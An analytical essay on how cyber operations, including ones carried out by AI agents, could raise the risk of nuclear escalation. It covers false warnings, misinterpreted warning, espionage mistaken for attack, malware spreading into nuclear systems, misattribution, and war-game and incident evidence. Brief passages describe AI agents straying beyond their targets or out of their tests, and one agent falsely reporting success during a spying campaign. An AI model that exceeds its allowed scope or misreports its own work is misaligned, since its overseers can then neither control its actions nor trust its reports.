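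Stuxnet is good evidence that a skilled state can deceive trained staff about their own equipment. It is weaker evidence about missile warning, where staff can compare different kinds of sensor and telephone the sites that operate them. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019), which catalogues 21 ways cyber operations might lead to nuclear escalation, notes that Stuxnet also took years to prepare. Lindsay mentions that Israel reportedly used cyber operations to disable Syrian air defences during a 2007 raid on a nuclear facility. Those defences were closer in function to missile warning than Stuxnet's target was, but they watched for aircraft, and Syria had no nuclear weapons to launch in reply.

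Acton argues that a state that doubted its ability to detect cyberattacks could rationally conclude that it might be under attack, even without any sign of one. Believing that its opponent was very skilled could be enough to lead it to this mistake. AI agents could therefore add to the danger without entering any nuclear network, because published demonstrations of their abilities make such an opponent easier to imagine.

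Fear of intrusion also makes ordinary faults harder to interpret. A government might blame a cyberattack for a breakdown caused by bad design or ageing parts. Acton adds that operators might be especially tempted to do so if they would otherwise take the blame themselves. If a chip failed during a crisis today, as one did in 1980, officials might spend the first hours looking for a foreign hacker.

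If a missile warning is false, everyone finds out when no missiles arrive, provided that nobody has acted before then. A mistaken suspicion of a cyberattack can last as long as the crisis because no comparable event disproves it.

### Misinterpreted warning

Interference with a warning system can cause alarm even if the system never shows a missile. James Acton calls one version of this "misinterpreted warning". *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) defines it as a case in which a country mistakes non-nuclear attacks on its command and warning systems for preparations for nuclear use, and wrongly concludes that a nuclear attack is coming.

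*Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities*, a 2018 International Security brief by Acton, describes a hypothetical conflict in which Russia is firing conventional missiles at targets in Europe and American missile defences are stopping them. Russia attacks the American early-warning system to weaken those defences, but the United States might think Russia is trying to ensure that a limited nuclear strike on the American homeland would get through.

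It would be fairly reasonable to infer a coming nuclear strike from interference with warning systems if those systems had only a nuclear role. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) explains that Russia or China would then attack them only to prepare for nuclear use. But many of the American systems also serve conventional missions, which gives an enemy in a conventional war another motive for interfering with them. Interference is therefore much weaker evidence of a coming nuclear strike.

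Acton thinks cyber operations could cause the same mistake even in systems with a purely nuclear role. For example, malware could have spread there by accident or been placed there only to collect information. An AI agent straying from its target would be another innocent explanation, but the victim would probably not think of it first.

Acton applies misinterpreted warning mainly to the United States because it could affect even a country that does not fear losing its nuclear forces. Russia and China worry more about whether their forces would survive, so they might see interference as the start of an attempt to disarm them. Acton and colleagues suggest that if Russia lost its warning satellites, it might start preparing missiles to launch at very short notice. China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, but if it dispersed its mobile missiles for safety, Washington might think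 it was preparing to fire them.

In all of these cases, Acton's brief considers nuclear use less likely than threats or conventional strikes on anti-satellite weapons deep inside the enemy's territory. Such strikes could still be very escalatory if the United States had previously avoided targets there. The US government has also encouraged others to take the possibility of nuclear use seriously by stating in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that it might use nuclear weapons in response to non-nuclear attacks on these systems.

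The risk depends heavily on whether leaders know they could be making this mistake. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) argues that a government aware of the conventional motives for interference would be less likely to respond provocatively. Acton and colleagues found that people in Russia and China generally did not regard inadvertent escalation as a serious risk. The researchers think this belief makes such escalation more likely, because leaders take fewer precautions in peacetime and more readily assume the worst about ambiguous events in war.

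### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much a small chance of tampering can matter. All of its numbers are invented.

The odds of an attack compare the chance that one is happening with the chance that it isn't. A warning changes them by multiplication:

odds after the warning = odds before the warning × strength of the evidence

The strength of a warning as evidence is how many times more likely it is when there is an attack than when there isn't. Suppose a satellite and a radar are each 1,000 times more likely to report an attack when there is one. If their errors are independent, reports from both multiply the odds of an attack by 1,000 × 1,000, or one million, which is why dual phenomenology (checking a warning with two different kinds of sensor) is so valuable.

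Now suppose there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that a single intrusion has made both sensors report an attack that isn't happening. Without this risk, both would give a false report about once in a million times. With it, they would do so about 101 times in a million, and an intrusion would cause 100 of those false reports. The multiplier therefore falls from a million to about 9,900.

| | Odds of attack before the warning | Odds after it, if the sensors are independent | Odds after it, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of shared corruption |
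|---|---|---|---|
| Calm day | 1 to 100,000 | 10 to 1 | about 1 to 10 |
| Crisis | 1 to 100 | 10,000 to 1 | about 99 to 1 |

On the calm day, an officer who ignored the small chance of tampering would think an attack was probably under way, while one who allowed for it would think the warning was probably false. In the crisis, the chance of tampering weakens the evidence just as much, but leaders would still be about 99% sure of an attack. A false warning would therefore be much more likely to convince them than on the calm day.

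Adding sensors would not help much if the same intrusion could corrupt them all. A third sensor of the same quality that the intrusion could also corrupt would raise the multiplier only from 9,900 to about 10,000. One that the intrusion could not affect would raise it to about 9.9 million. Keeping sensors separate therefore matters more than having many of them or making each one more accurate.

The table assumes the same chance of tampering in both situations, but hostile intrusions are presumably more common in a crisis. If the chance in a crisis were 1 in 100, a warning would multiply the odds of an attack by only about 100, which would make them even. The chance of tampering would then determine whether leaders should be nearly certain of an attack or completely unsure, and nobody on duty could know that chance.

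An all-clear becomes less reliable for a similar reason. Two independent sensors would very rarely miss the same attack, so when neither detects one, that is normally excellent evidence that none is coming. If one intrusion could silence both sensors, they might miss a real attack much more often. Such tampering is also most likely when an attack is coming, because the attacker has an obvious motive to hide it.

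Doubt about sensors also makes false alarms harder to dismiss. American officers rejected the alarms of 1979 and 1980 largely because other sensors showed no missiles. If they had doubted those sensors too, they would have lost their best reason for judging the alarms false.

### Schneider's network argument

Whether one intrusion could corrupt several sources of warning depends on how a country has connected them. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) argues that most writing on cyber operations and nuclear war overlooks this.

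A network consists of nodes, such as sensors, command posts and data centres, and the links between them. Schneider borrows from percolation theory, which studies how many nodes or links a network can lose before it stops working. The internet has so many small nodes, with so many routes between them, that it can lose a large number at random and still work. A network with a few large hubs and few routes can fail after losing only a few nodes. States still have good reasons to centralise their nuclear networks, since hubs are efficient and make it easier to control who can give orders.

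She combines this distinction with entanglement to get four types of network:

| | Few large nodes, limited pathways | Many small nodes, multiple pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and conventional parts entangled | Highest chance of inadvertent nuclear use | Highest chance of accidental nuclear use |
| Nuclear and conventional parts separate | Highest chance of deliberate nuclear use | Most resilient to cyberattack, but least efficient and most expensive |

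She argues that if a nuclear network is separate and has only a few hubs, an attacker can be fairly sure what it is attacking and that the damage will be widespread. That confidence might tempt it to strike first. If the hubs also serve conventional forces, they are attractive targets in a conventional war, and an attacker could damage nuclear systems without intending to. If nuclear and conventional forces instead share many small nodes, each node is worth less to an attacker, but the network is so complicated that even its owners may not foresee the effects of a fault.

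These are hypotheses, and they can't be tested against past cases because no nuclear use has followed a cyberattack. The table ranks the dangers but doesn't estimate their size.

The argument is partly reassuring when applied to warning systems. For most of the nuclear age, warning of a missile launch depended on a few satellites. Modern forces use many more sensors of different kinds, and software can compare their readings and discard those that don't fit. An intruder who corrupted one sensor would change little, and corrupting many different ones would mean breaking into each separately. Schneider allows for exceptions where only a few sensors can provide a certain kind of warning, or where many come from the same supplier and share a weakness. Relatively few sensors can detect a missile launch, so her reassurance probably applies better to general intelligence than to launch warning.

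A small number of processing centres combine these reports, increasingly with the help of AI, and send the results to commanders. An error at that stage can affect the whole assessment, however many sensors contributed to it. This means the sensors are no longer independent in the sense used in the worked example. Schneider notes that duplicate centres could reduce this weakness but would add expense and complexity.

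She ranks cyber operations by how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they could do. Losing a command centre could be disastrous, but it would be an extremely difficult target. Interfering with a single sensor would achieve little. Shutting down a processing centre would be hard, and backup equipment would probably limit the interruption. She ranks operations that make people doubt their data as the most dangerous, because she thinks they are more feasible and that even small changes could lead operators to distrust everything they see. Leaders who feared for their systems might put forces on alert or give lower commanders authority to fire, and a minor malfunction could then lead to nuclear use.

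In the Texas National Security Review interview, she illustrated loss of trust with a story from the early 2000s, when she was a young officer in South Korea. Her job was to watch a screen and call a general if North Korean forces seemed to be coming south. When the screen seemed to show this, a more experienced colleague explained that the few sensors working at that time of day tended to malfunction in known ways, so she could ignore that part of the picture and trust the rest. With the many sensors in use today, she said, "I would either believe everything or I would believe nothing."

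The story explains the problem well, but it is one person's memory of a conventional warning post. Her article also applies the term "accidental use" too broadly, since a launch a leader ordered because of false data would be inadvertent escalation.

She has since focused more on misplaced confidence. In the interview, she said that most real escalation to war has been deliberate, and that she now worries more about attackers who feel certain of success than about confused defenders. She also suggested that future work could examine whether AI systems designed to sound confident could make people too sure of manipulated data.

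### Reasons a false warning might fail

Separate sensors remain the best protection against a false alarm, as long as staff can see some reports that have not passed through the same processing centre. They help less against misinterpreted warning, because even if every sensor correctly showed that no missile was in flight, leaders would still have to guess why the enemy had interfered with the system and what it would do next.

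AI could provide another check. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how it might look for unusual patterns in sensor readings that suggest a fault, although staff could also trust it too much. The AI would be most useful against tampering if staff had good reason to think the intruder had not reached it too.

Agahi also points out that AI may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a real threat. People can ask why anyone would attack now, and with so few missiles, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. This reasoning works best when tensions are low, because an attack is more believable in a crisis. That is why the worked example starts with much higher odds of an attack in the crisis case.

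The main sceptical argument is that leaders are cautious. Lindsay counts hundreds if not thousands of false alarms without a single decision to launch, though he leaves open whether luck or reliable organisations explain this. (He uses "misinterpreted warning" for ordinary false alarms, which is broader than Acton's meaning.) He considers any story about a false warning incomplete unless it explains why leaders would act at once instead of waiting for more evidence. Doubt could even calm a crisis, because a government that finds its command system compromised learns that it might do worse in a war than it had thought. Schneider accepts much of this, citing war games and Cold War cases as evidence that people seem "overly cautious" about nuclear false alarms, especially those that involve cyber weaknesses.

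This is a strong reply to the idea that one false alarm would probably start a war, but it is less convincing where waiting looks dangerous. A country whose submarines could retaliate days later loses little by waiting for more evidence, but a country with a few vulnerable missiles may fear losing them if it waits.

Lindsay adds that operations against nuclear command systems are extremely difficult, and he judges all of his scenarios very unlikely. AI agents have made the technical work easier since he wrote in 2019, but an attacker would still need access to the network and detailed knowledge of how the other side's staff check a warning. Those requirements make it hard to fake an attack convincingly. They do less to prevent misinterpreted warning or a loss of trust, because even an intrusion that fooled nobody could cause either one.

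## How could lost communications or a discovered intrusion raise the risk?

Even without a false warning, leaders might lose contact with their forces or sensors and not know why. Or their technicians might find an intruder in a nuclear network and not know its purpose. In either case, leaders would know something was wrong but would have to guess who caused it and what would happen next.

Acton made the central argument about this danger in his 2020 essay on cyber warfare. He describes three new ways a state could wrongly conclude that its opponent was threatening its nuclear forces. The state could mistake espionage for an attack, find that malware meant for conventional forces had spread into its nuclear systems, or blame its opponent for something a third party did. In each case, whoever carried out the original act may have thought it fairly harmless.

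Acton wrote before AI agents could carry out intrusions on their own. There appears to be no published study of how such agents would change his three mechanisms, so any answer has to be inferred from what agents have done elsewhere.

### Use-or-lose pressure

A mistaken belief that an attack has begun is dangerous mainly because it creates use-or-lose pressure, the incentive to use nuclear weapons before losing them or the ability to command them. A government that expects an enemy to destroy its missiles or cut off its contact with their crews may fear that waiting will leave it unable to retaliate.

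Acton thinks a government in this position would be more likely to use nuclear weapons in a limited way, to terrify its opponent into backing down, than to try to destroy the opponent's whole force. It might instead make threats or disperse its mobile missiles, which could make nuclear use more likely later. He thinks China, Russia, Pakistan and probably North Korea already have an acute fear of being disarmed. Lindsay thinks the most dangerous pairing is a country with a small arsenal and weak cyber defences facing a stronger nuclear power with good hackers, such as North Korea facing the United States.

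Critics doubt that use-or-lose pressure would lead to a launch. Lindsay calls launching "not strictly a rational move", because a government that is losing its forces and expects retaliation should find negotiation more attractive. Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, call use-or-lose a false dilemma, because leaders rarely if ever have only the choice between using their weapons and losing them. They add that writers who warn of this danger seldom explain why starting a nuclear war would be the least bad option.

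A simple comparison shows where the critics are strongest. Let p be the chance, in the leaders' minds, that a disarming attack is coming. Let D be the harm they expect from that attack, and N the harm from the nuclear war they would start by firing first. If waiting costs nothing when no attack comes, firing first makes sense only if

p × D > N

If launching would do as much harm as being disarmed, even near-certainty of an attack would not justify it. If being disarmed would be twice as bad, leaders would have to think an attack more likely than not before launching. By the same comparison, smaller steps are justified at a much lower chance of attack. If dispersing missiles would fully protect them and do one-hundredth as much harm as being disarmed, any chance of attack above 1% would justify it.

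The critics are therefore probably right that few frightened governments would choose to launch, but many might take steps that look to the other side like launch preparations. A leader who believed that one small nuclear strike would end the war might also put N much too low.

### When a link goes silent

Staff can check a false warning against other sensors, but they have much less to check when a unit goes silent. The unit could be under attack, or a part could have failed. When the United States lost contact with 50 of its missiles in 2010, no crisis was under way, so engineers were free to look for a fault.

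Officers in a crisis might regard a communications blackout as an attack. Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner, interviewed military officers who tended to do so. Acton, who cites these interviews, calls them dated because newer technology has made a blackout far less likely. But officers may still make that assumption, and the possibility of a cyberattack gives them a modern reason to.

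In the most extreme case Acton describes, a state would discover a cyberattack only when it tried to launch its weapons and couldn't. No inspection can completely rule out such an attack, so a government can fear one when there has been none, and may then blame hackers for an ordinary breakdown. AI agents would probably make this mistake more likely. Disrupting several unrelated systems at once used to require several skilled teams, which was a good reason to attribute simultaneous failures to bad luck. That reason is weaker when agents can attack many systems in parallel.

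During the Cold War, a secret American programme called Canopy Wing was designed to disrupt Soviet control of nuclear and conventional forces. Warsaw Pact officials learned of it through spies, and Lindsay quotes their recollection that it "sent ice-cold shivers down our spines". Because they had discovered a plan rather than an attack in progress, their reaction is evidence that they were alarmed, but not of how far a government would go in response.

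### Espionage mistaken for an attack

States have a defensive reason to spy on each other's nuclear forces, since they want to know whether anyone is preparing to use them. Cyber espionage can monitor those forces continuously, while a high-resolution satellite in low orbit can image a given place only when it passes overhead. A government that expects to escape detection may therefore think cyber espionage is worth the risk.

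If the target discovers the intruder, Acton expects it to have two worries. The first is that the intruder may have learned something that would help an enemy destroy the target's weapons, such as the locations of mobile missiles. This worry arises even if the target is sure that the intruder only wanted information. A country can't normally tell whether its camouflage has fooled a satellite, but if it finds an intruder, it knows for certain that some of its defences have failed.

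The second worry is that malware that appears to be spying may be meant for sabotage. Working out what it can do takes time, and leaders may have to act before they know. Even if investigators proved that it could only copy data, someone else could use the same flaw to install something destructive until engineers found and repaired the flaw. Lindsay points out that Stuxnet began as reconnaissance before it damaged Iran's centrifuges, so a suspicious government has a precedent for this fear.

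Lindsay also identifies a gap in the argument, which is that a state that finds and removes an intruder during a crisis regains some confidence in its own systems, and with it the ability to retaliate, so it would need some further reason to launch. He suggests that it might take the intrusion as proof that the enemy had already decided on war.

An AI agent's code would reveal even less about its purpose, partly because the agent could write new tools after breaking in. An agent might also collect in an hour what human spies would gather over months, and that burst of activity could look like last-minute preparation for war. Current agents are fairly conspicuous, so defenders might catch them more often.

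No state is publicly known to have found a spy in its nuclear networks and mistaken the intrusion for the start of an attack. This mechanism is still hypothetical, but its technical basis is well founded because spying and sabotage begin in the same way.

### Malware that spreads into nuclear systems

Acton's second mechanism is malware escaping from the conventional networks it was meant for because of a design flaw, poor intelligence or a mistake in carrying out the operation. Military planners can often estimate the chance that a missile will miss and hit a nearby building. To estimate the chance that malware will escape, they need to know how the target's networks connect, and they usually can't test the malware on the real target without giving it away.

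Entanglement between nuclear and conventional systems makes such accidents more likely. Every nuclear-armed state except the United Kingdom has aircraft or missiles that can carry either kind of weapon, so even a state that tried to separate its nuclear and conventional networks would have some connections between them. In 2019 Acton argued that the danger was growing, partly because the United States, and probably Russia and China, were relying more on equipment that nuclear and conventional forces share. All three were also developing plans to attack command systems in a conventional war.

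The 2022 attack on the satellite company Viasat shows how an attack on a shared network can reach beyond its target. It began about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February. MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022) reports that the Ukrainian military relied on Viasat for command and control. The UK government's *Russia behind cyber-attack with Europe-wide impact an hour before Ukraine invasion* (2022) names the Ukrainian military as the probable main target.

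Most of the affected customers were outside Ukraine. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports several thousand in Ukraine and tens of thousands in the rest of Europe. Raju and Saalman's *Space attacks and cyberattacks in Ukraine* reports that the attack disrupted emergency services in France and cut off remote monitoring and control of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. It cites a notice from the turbine maker Enercon that over 95% of its affected turbines were back online by 19 April, nearly eight weeks after the attack.

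The military benefit to Russia is less clear. MIT Technology Review describes an immediate and significant loss of communications, while a Ukrainian official suggested the attack had "partially succeeded". EuRepoC, a European research project that records cyber incidents, reports that the attack is understood to have had little effect on the military campaign. These accounts can all be true if the Ukrainians lost significant communications at first and then found other ways to communicate.

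The attack affected several NATO members, including nuclear-armed France, but did not lead to nuclear escalation. Western governments responded by publicly blaming Russia. This is mildly reassuring about how governments treat accidental damage, but it is little evidence about nuclear command. None of these accounts connects the network with nuclear orders, Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and losing contact with a wind farm gives no one reason to fear being disarmed.

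Malware has often spread further than its makers intended, as Stuxnet did, but no public case involves a nuclear command system. Agents could make such accidents rarer, because an agent may be able to recognise a nuclear system and withdraw, while a worm just copies itself. But some agents strayed out of their tests in 2026, which is a reason not to count on this. An agent that strayed into a nuclear network might also cause more alarm than a worm, because it would look as though someone had sent it. A worm found there would look like an accident if it had also infected thousands of unrelated computers.

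### Blaming the wrong country

Acton thinks one country's cyber intrusion could accidentally lead to conflict between two other nuclear powers. China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to penetrate American nuclear networks at the same time. If the United States found an intruder during a confrontation with one of them, it might feel it had to assume that country was responsible. Cold War strategists sometimes worried about a deliberate version, in which China would fire nuclear weapons at one or both superpowers so that they would blame and destroy each other. Acton calls that fear absurd, since such a war would have been a disaster for China too.

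Of Acton's three mechanisms, this one has the clearest precedent. Richard Clarke, who worked at the White House during the break-ins of February 1998, later said that American officials "assumed" Iraq was responsible. The culprits were teenagers, whom Acton places in Canada, Israel and the United States. So a government suspected the wrong party just before a possible war. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, the teenagers are not known to have reached any nuclear system, and the United States is not known to have acted on its suspicion.

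Investigators usually identify an attacker more accurately when they have more time, which a crisis may not allow. On 10 May 2022, Western governments formally blamed Russia for the Viasat attack, 75 days after it happened, even though Russia was the obvious suspect. They may have been privately sure much earlier and waited to make a joint announcement.

Lindsay doubts that a government would make this mistake about its nuclear systems. Very few countries could seriously disrupt them, so there would be few suspects, and the high stakes would give the government good reason to investigate carefully. Agents weaken the first point by giving more groups the technical skill. Several groups could also use the same downloaded model, and then their methods would reveal less about who they were.

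More intrusions would also make it more likely that one is discovered during a crisis. If defenders found an intruder in a nuclear-related network once every two years on average, at random times, the chance of a discovery during any particular two-week crisis would be about 2%. If AI agents' intrusions made such discoveries ten times as frequent, the chance would be about 17%. These rates are invented, and officials who saw frequent discoveries might also learn that most intrusions have no serious consequences.

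### Responses that add danger

Governments that fear cyberattack might make their weapons easier to use, even in peacetime and before any intrusion. That would leave less protection against mistakes.

One response is to keep forces at higher alert, or plan to launch them before incoming missiles land. Acton wrote in 2019 that China seemed to be considering such a plan, more likely as a temporary measure in a crisis than as an everyday one. A country that intends to retaliate only after an attack can tolerate losing some warning sensors, but one that intends to launch on warning may feel it has to act before the sensors fail.

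In the *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018), the Department of Defense argued that low alert is risky too, because taking land-based missiles off alert would force the country to rush them back to readiness in a crisis. That is a reasonable argument against changing alert levels in a hurry, which a government frightened by an intrusion might also do.

Predelegation means giving lower commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated conditions, for example if they lose contact with national leaders. It makes an attack on communications less useful, because cutting off the leaders no longer prevents retaliation. But a commander might mistake a local breakdown for an attack, or order a launch in circumstances the leaders never approved. The risk of an unapproved launch grows with the number of people who have the authority. A government that feared its networks could be hacked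 would have reason to predelegate to officers who can order a launch without electronic communications. This would be especially dangerous because those officers are numerous and fairly junior. The United States no longer predelegates this authority, according to Acton.

A government might also remove the electronic locks on its weapons because it feared that a hacker could use them to block an authorised launch. Removing the locks would make the weapons more likely to work when ordered, but would leave them less protected against unauthorised use. Acton describes predelegation and the removal of locks as steps worried states could take, and gives no example of a state taking either because of cyber threats.

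### The American nuclear threat

Under the 2018 review, the United States could answer a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which could include significant attacks on American or allied nuclear forces, their command and control, or their warning systems. The passage does not mention cyberattacks, but its wording is broad enough to cover them. It does not commit the United States to a nuclear response, and the department deliberately kept some ambiguity about when it would respond this way.

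That was a change from the previous review, in 2010. The Biden administration's 2022 review used narrower wording, referring to a "narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks" (Liang 2026, *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*).

The option still appears to stand. In March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, told senators there would be no formal posture review and that the policy from President Trump's first term was "very good". *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reports that in August Colby and the commander of US nuclear forces confirmed the declared policy would stay unchanged. Neither seems to have announced a change by early December. It is slightly unclear whether "unchanged" refers to the 2018 or the 2022 wording, but both allow a nuclear response to a sufficiently serious non-nuclear attack.

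The threat could discourage an enemy from deliberately attacking American command systems, and Acton accepts that rivals can learn from public statements how dangerous such attacks are. But he considers this threat disproportionate and thinks rivals may dismiss it as bluster. It also can't deter an intrusion that nobody ordered. A government that learned its agent had entered an American warning system without orders might fear nuclear retaliation and put its own forces on alert.

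China, by contrast, has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances", according to the NPT Briefing Book's *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026). That pledge would rule out a nuclear response to a cyberattack. Some American scholars doubt that it would hold under enough pressure. Kroenig and Massa quote one of them, Thomas Christensen, who thought that even if China generally kept to the pledge, it might escalate if conventional strikes on its command centres looked like the start of a disarming attack.

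### Why leaders might wait

Acton calls a cyberattack that permanently shut down a country's nuclear command system "fanciful". Given enough time, the country could find other ways to send orders, some of which might not need electronics. He thinks a cyberattack could at most act as a "pause button". It would probably achieve less, because nuclear-armed states are likely to have several command systems and an attack would not affect them all equally. Leaders who expect to regain contact with their forces have a good reason not to fire in the meantime.

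A pause could still help an attacker who was ready to strike with other weapons. It would give them more time to destroy missiles on the ground, and a disorganised retaliation would be easier for missile defences to stop. Leaders who lost contact with their forces would therefore want to know whether missiles were on the way, which would be hard to tell if they had also lost their warning sensors. Acton reports that the United States has fewer backup communication channels than it did in the Cold War because of cost-cutting, and that too little is public to say whether the same is true of Russia and China.

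Some historical evidence supports the view that leaders would wait. Kroenig and Massa studied the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War and the rivalry between India and Pakistan. They found that nuclear-armed states had used or threatened systems with both nuclear and conventional roles for decades without causing nuclear escalation. This is reasonable evidence that entanglement alone does not make nuclear war likely. It is weaker evidence about a large conventional war between major nuclear powers, which has never happened, let alone one that included a cyberattack on nuclear command.

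Caution would help least if the victim did not know about the attack. Lindsay considers this the most dangerous of his 21 scenarios. An attacker who had secretly disabled an opponent's command system couldn't threaten the opponent by revealing the attack, because the opponent would then repair the damage. The attacker would expect to win a war, while the opponent would still believe it could retaliate and see no reason to back down. Both governments could rationally choose to fight. Lindsay admits that disabling such a well-protected system would be very difficult.

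An AI agent might also wrongly report success, as Claude sometimes did in the 2025 spying campaign. An attacking government that believed the false report might start a war expecting no retaliation.

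## Do cyber operations lead to escalation in practice?

Most scholars of nuclear weapons expect cyber operations to make nuclear war more likely. They reason from theories of deterrence, as Acton does when he describes how a state could misread an intrusion. Scholars of cyber conflict look at what happened after real attacks, or how people respond in war games and surveys, and most have found little sign that cyberattacks make crises more violent. Schneider describes both camps in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*.

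A 2022 North Korean law supports the first camp. It threatens pre-emptive nuclear war if a "fatal military attack" on important strategic targets seems to be coming, and a government with that policy might not need much evidence of hacking before it acted. The second camp has the advantage of drawing on records of what leaders did rather than on theoretical predictions. But those records contain almost nothing about nuclear command, and no large database of attacks on NC3 exists, so three researchers ran a war game to produce their own evidence.

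### A war game about hacked nuclear forces

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes games held between 2018 and 2020 in which 580 people, in 115 teams, played the leaders of an imaginary country. About 71% of the players were American, and 56% had at least 15 years of professional experience. Roughly one in six was a nuclear specialist, and a similar share were cyber specialists. The rest ranged from students to a former head of state.

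Each team of four to six people faced a nuclear-armed neighbour of equal strength. In the first crisis, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and announced that it had taken over the region. In the second, it had invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first. Teams wrote one response plan for each crisis, and no opponent responded to the plans. All 115 teams played the first crisis and 97 played the second.

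The researchers randomly assigned teams to four groups, which differed only in whether a team had an exploit and whether it had a vulnerability. An exploit was a way of breaking into the neighbour's NC3 that would stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons. A vulnerability meant that the neighbour had the same kind of exploit against the team. The researchers described both in almost identical words, as having a high chance of success but an effect of unknown duration. They deliberately made the capability more powerful than a real one would probably be, because a weaker version was unlikely to influence players if this one didn't.

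| Team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first crisis | Planned a cyberattack on enemy NC3, second crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | just over 30% of the teams without an exploit | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | (same figure) | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. In the second, 9% did, or about eight teams based on the percentages for the two exploit groups, and all of them had an exploit. If exploits made no difference, the chance that all eight would be among the 50 teams that had one is about 0.4%. The link is probably real, although eight teams are too few to show how strong it is. The gap in alert levels during the first crisis could more easily be due to chance.

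### Why confidence was more dangerous than fear

The vulnerable teams were more cautious, whereas the use-or-lose pressure that many nuclear scholars expect should have made them the quickest to fire. Among players whose team had only a vulnerability, 60% in the first crisis and 48% in the second said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their own weapons would work. No team gave fear of hacking as its reason for using nuclear weapons.

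Cyber exploits made teams bolder. In the second crisis, 43 teams described plans for counterforce, which means destroying or disabling an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can use them. Of these, 20 relied on a cyberattack alone, 19 combined one with other counterforce attacks, such as air strikes, and only four planned no cyberattack. Teams apparently reasoned that bombing the missiles would be safer if a cyberattack temporarily stopped them from launching. Many players also regarded a cyberattack on nuclear command as covert and less escalatory than other options.

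The researchers call this overconfidence, which is partly a matter of interpretation because they had told the teams that the exploit would probably work. Better evidence of overconfidence is that some teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway. Some players also planned to repair their own vulnerability, although the researchers had said it was unclear how to do so. The players seem to have had more confidence in their own side's hacking than in the enemy's.

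A plan like this is dangerous because a government that lost contact with its missiles just as air strikes began to hit them would have far more reason to fear a disarming attack than one that had only found an intruder. If the cyberattack wore off early, the government would also still have missiles to fire.

Some teams responded to vulnerability by predelegating launch authority or automating retaliation. One told lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3. Schneider and colleagues do not say how common such plans were, but their examples support Acton's concern that worried states would weaken their own safeguards.

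The game did not test all the dangers described in earlier theories. Players learned of their vulnerability from an intelligence report and never had to interpret a false warning, a communications link that had gone silent, or an intruder whose purpose was unknown. They also faced no real consequences, which may have made them more reckless than real leaders but may also have made them less afraid, and fear is supposed to drive leaders to fire first. The result is therefore good evidence that knowing about a weakness does not by itself make people want to launch, but much weaker evidence about how they would behave if they believed missiles were on the way.

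### What the incident records show

The Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* describes a dataset of 433 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2020, identified from news stories and technical reports. Espionage made up 61% of the operations and simple disruption 28%, while about 11% did more serious damage. No operation scored above six on the dataset's one-to-ten severity scale, where ten means mass death as a direct result.

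Those scores measure the harm an attack did, not how the victim responded. They show that states have mostly used cyber operations for fairly limited purposes, but not how a victim would react to a more harmful attack. One of the more serious cases, a destructive Iranian attack on Albania in 2022, ended without force. Albania considered invoking NATO's mutual defence clause but expelled Iran's diplomats instead.

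*Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation* (Arfaoui, Engebretson and Harrath, 2026) found much more escalation than earlier studies, labelling 33 of 54 publicly documented campaigns from 2007 to 2025 as escalatory. It classified campaigns by whether they had a real operational effect, were linked to a state, were connected to a crisis and continued over time. Two people classified the campaigns separately and agreed on nearly every case. The result differs from earlier ones mainly because the study defines escalation differently. A sustained campaign during a crisis can count even if it leads to no armed violence, while earlier researchers usually looked for a move towards armed conflict. The proportion also can't be applied to cyber operations in general, since well-documented campaigns are probably more serious than most.

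*Invisible Digital Front* (Kostyuk and Zhukov, 2019) also tested whether cyberattacks change the course of a war, by comparing records of cyberattacks and physical violence in eastern Ukraine, with additional data from Syria's civil war. It found that the cyberattacks had little or no effect on the fighting. A Carnegie Endowment paper on the war in Ukraine since Russia's full invasion similarly concludes that Russian cyberattacks may have helped modestly at the start, when the Viasat attack took place, but have done negligible damage since.

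Riedel and Runge (2025) found that cyberattacks on states correlate with physical conflict. This is compatible with the Ukrainian result, because a political crisis can increase both without either causing the other. The correlation still matters for nuclear risk because it suggests that intrusions are more common when tensions between governments are already high.

### India and Pakistan in 2025

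The May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan is a more relevant test because both countries have nuclear weapons. India struck Pakistan on 7 May after a terrorist attack in April, and the fighting lasted four days. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* describes the conflict as the most serious military crisis between the two countries in decades.

Groups sympathetic to India leaked data from Pakistan's tax authority, according to the Stimson Center's *India Pakistan Cyber Skirmishes and the Challenge of Attribution*. *Digital War*, a brief from the Indian defence research institute MP-IDSA, reports that Pakistani-affiliated groups attacked Indian targets, including army school websites, but caused no significant disruption. Taiwan Insight's *From Missiles to Malware* (2025) concludes that such operations mainly distracted the other side and did not determine the course of the campaign.

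India and Pakistan fought while hackers attacked both countries, and the conflict stayed conventional. Political restraint may partly explain this. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that in crises from 1999 to 2025, Indian and Pakistani leaders were considerably more restrained in their nuclear rhetoric and actions than people commonly recognise. But school websites and a tax authority are very different targets from nuclear command systems, so the case is weak evidence of how either government would react to an intrusion into those systems. Public information about the conflict is also poor, and both sides spread false claims.

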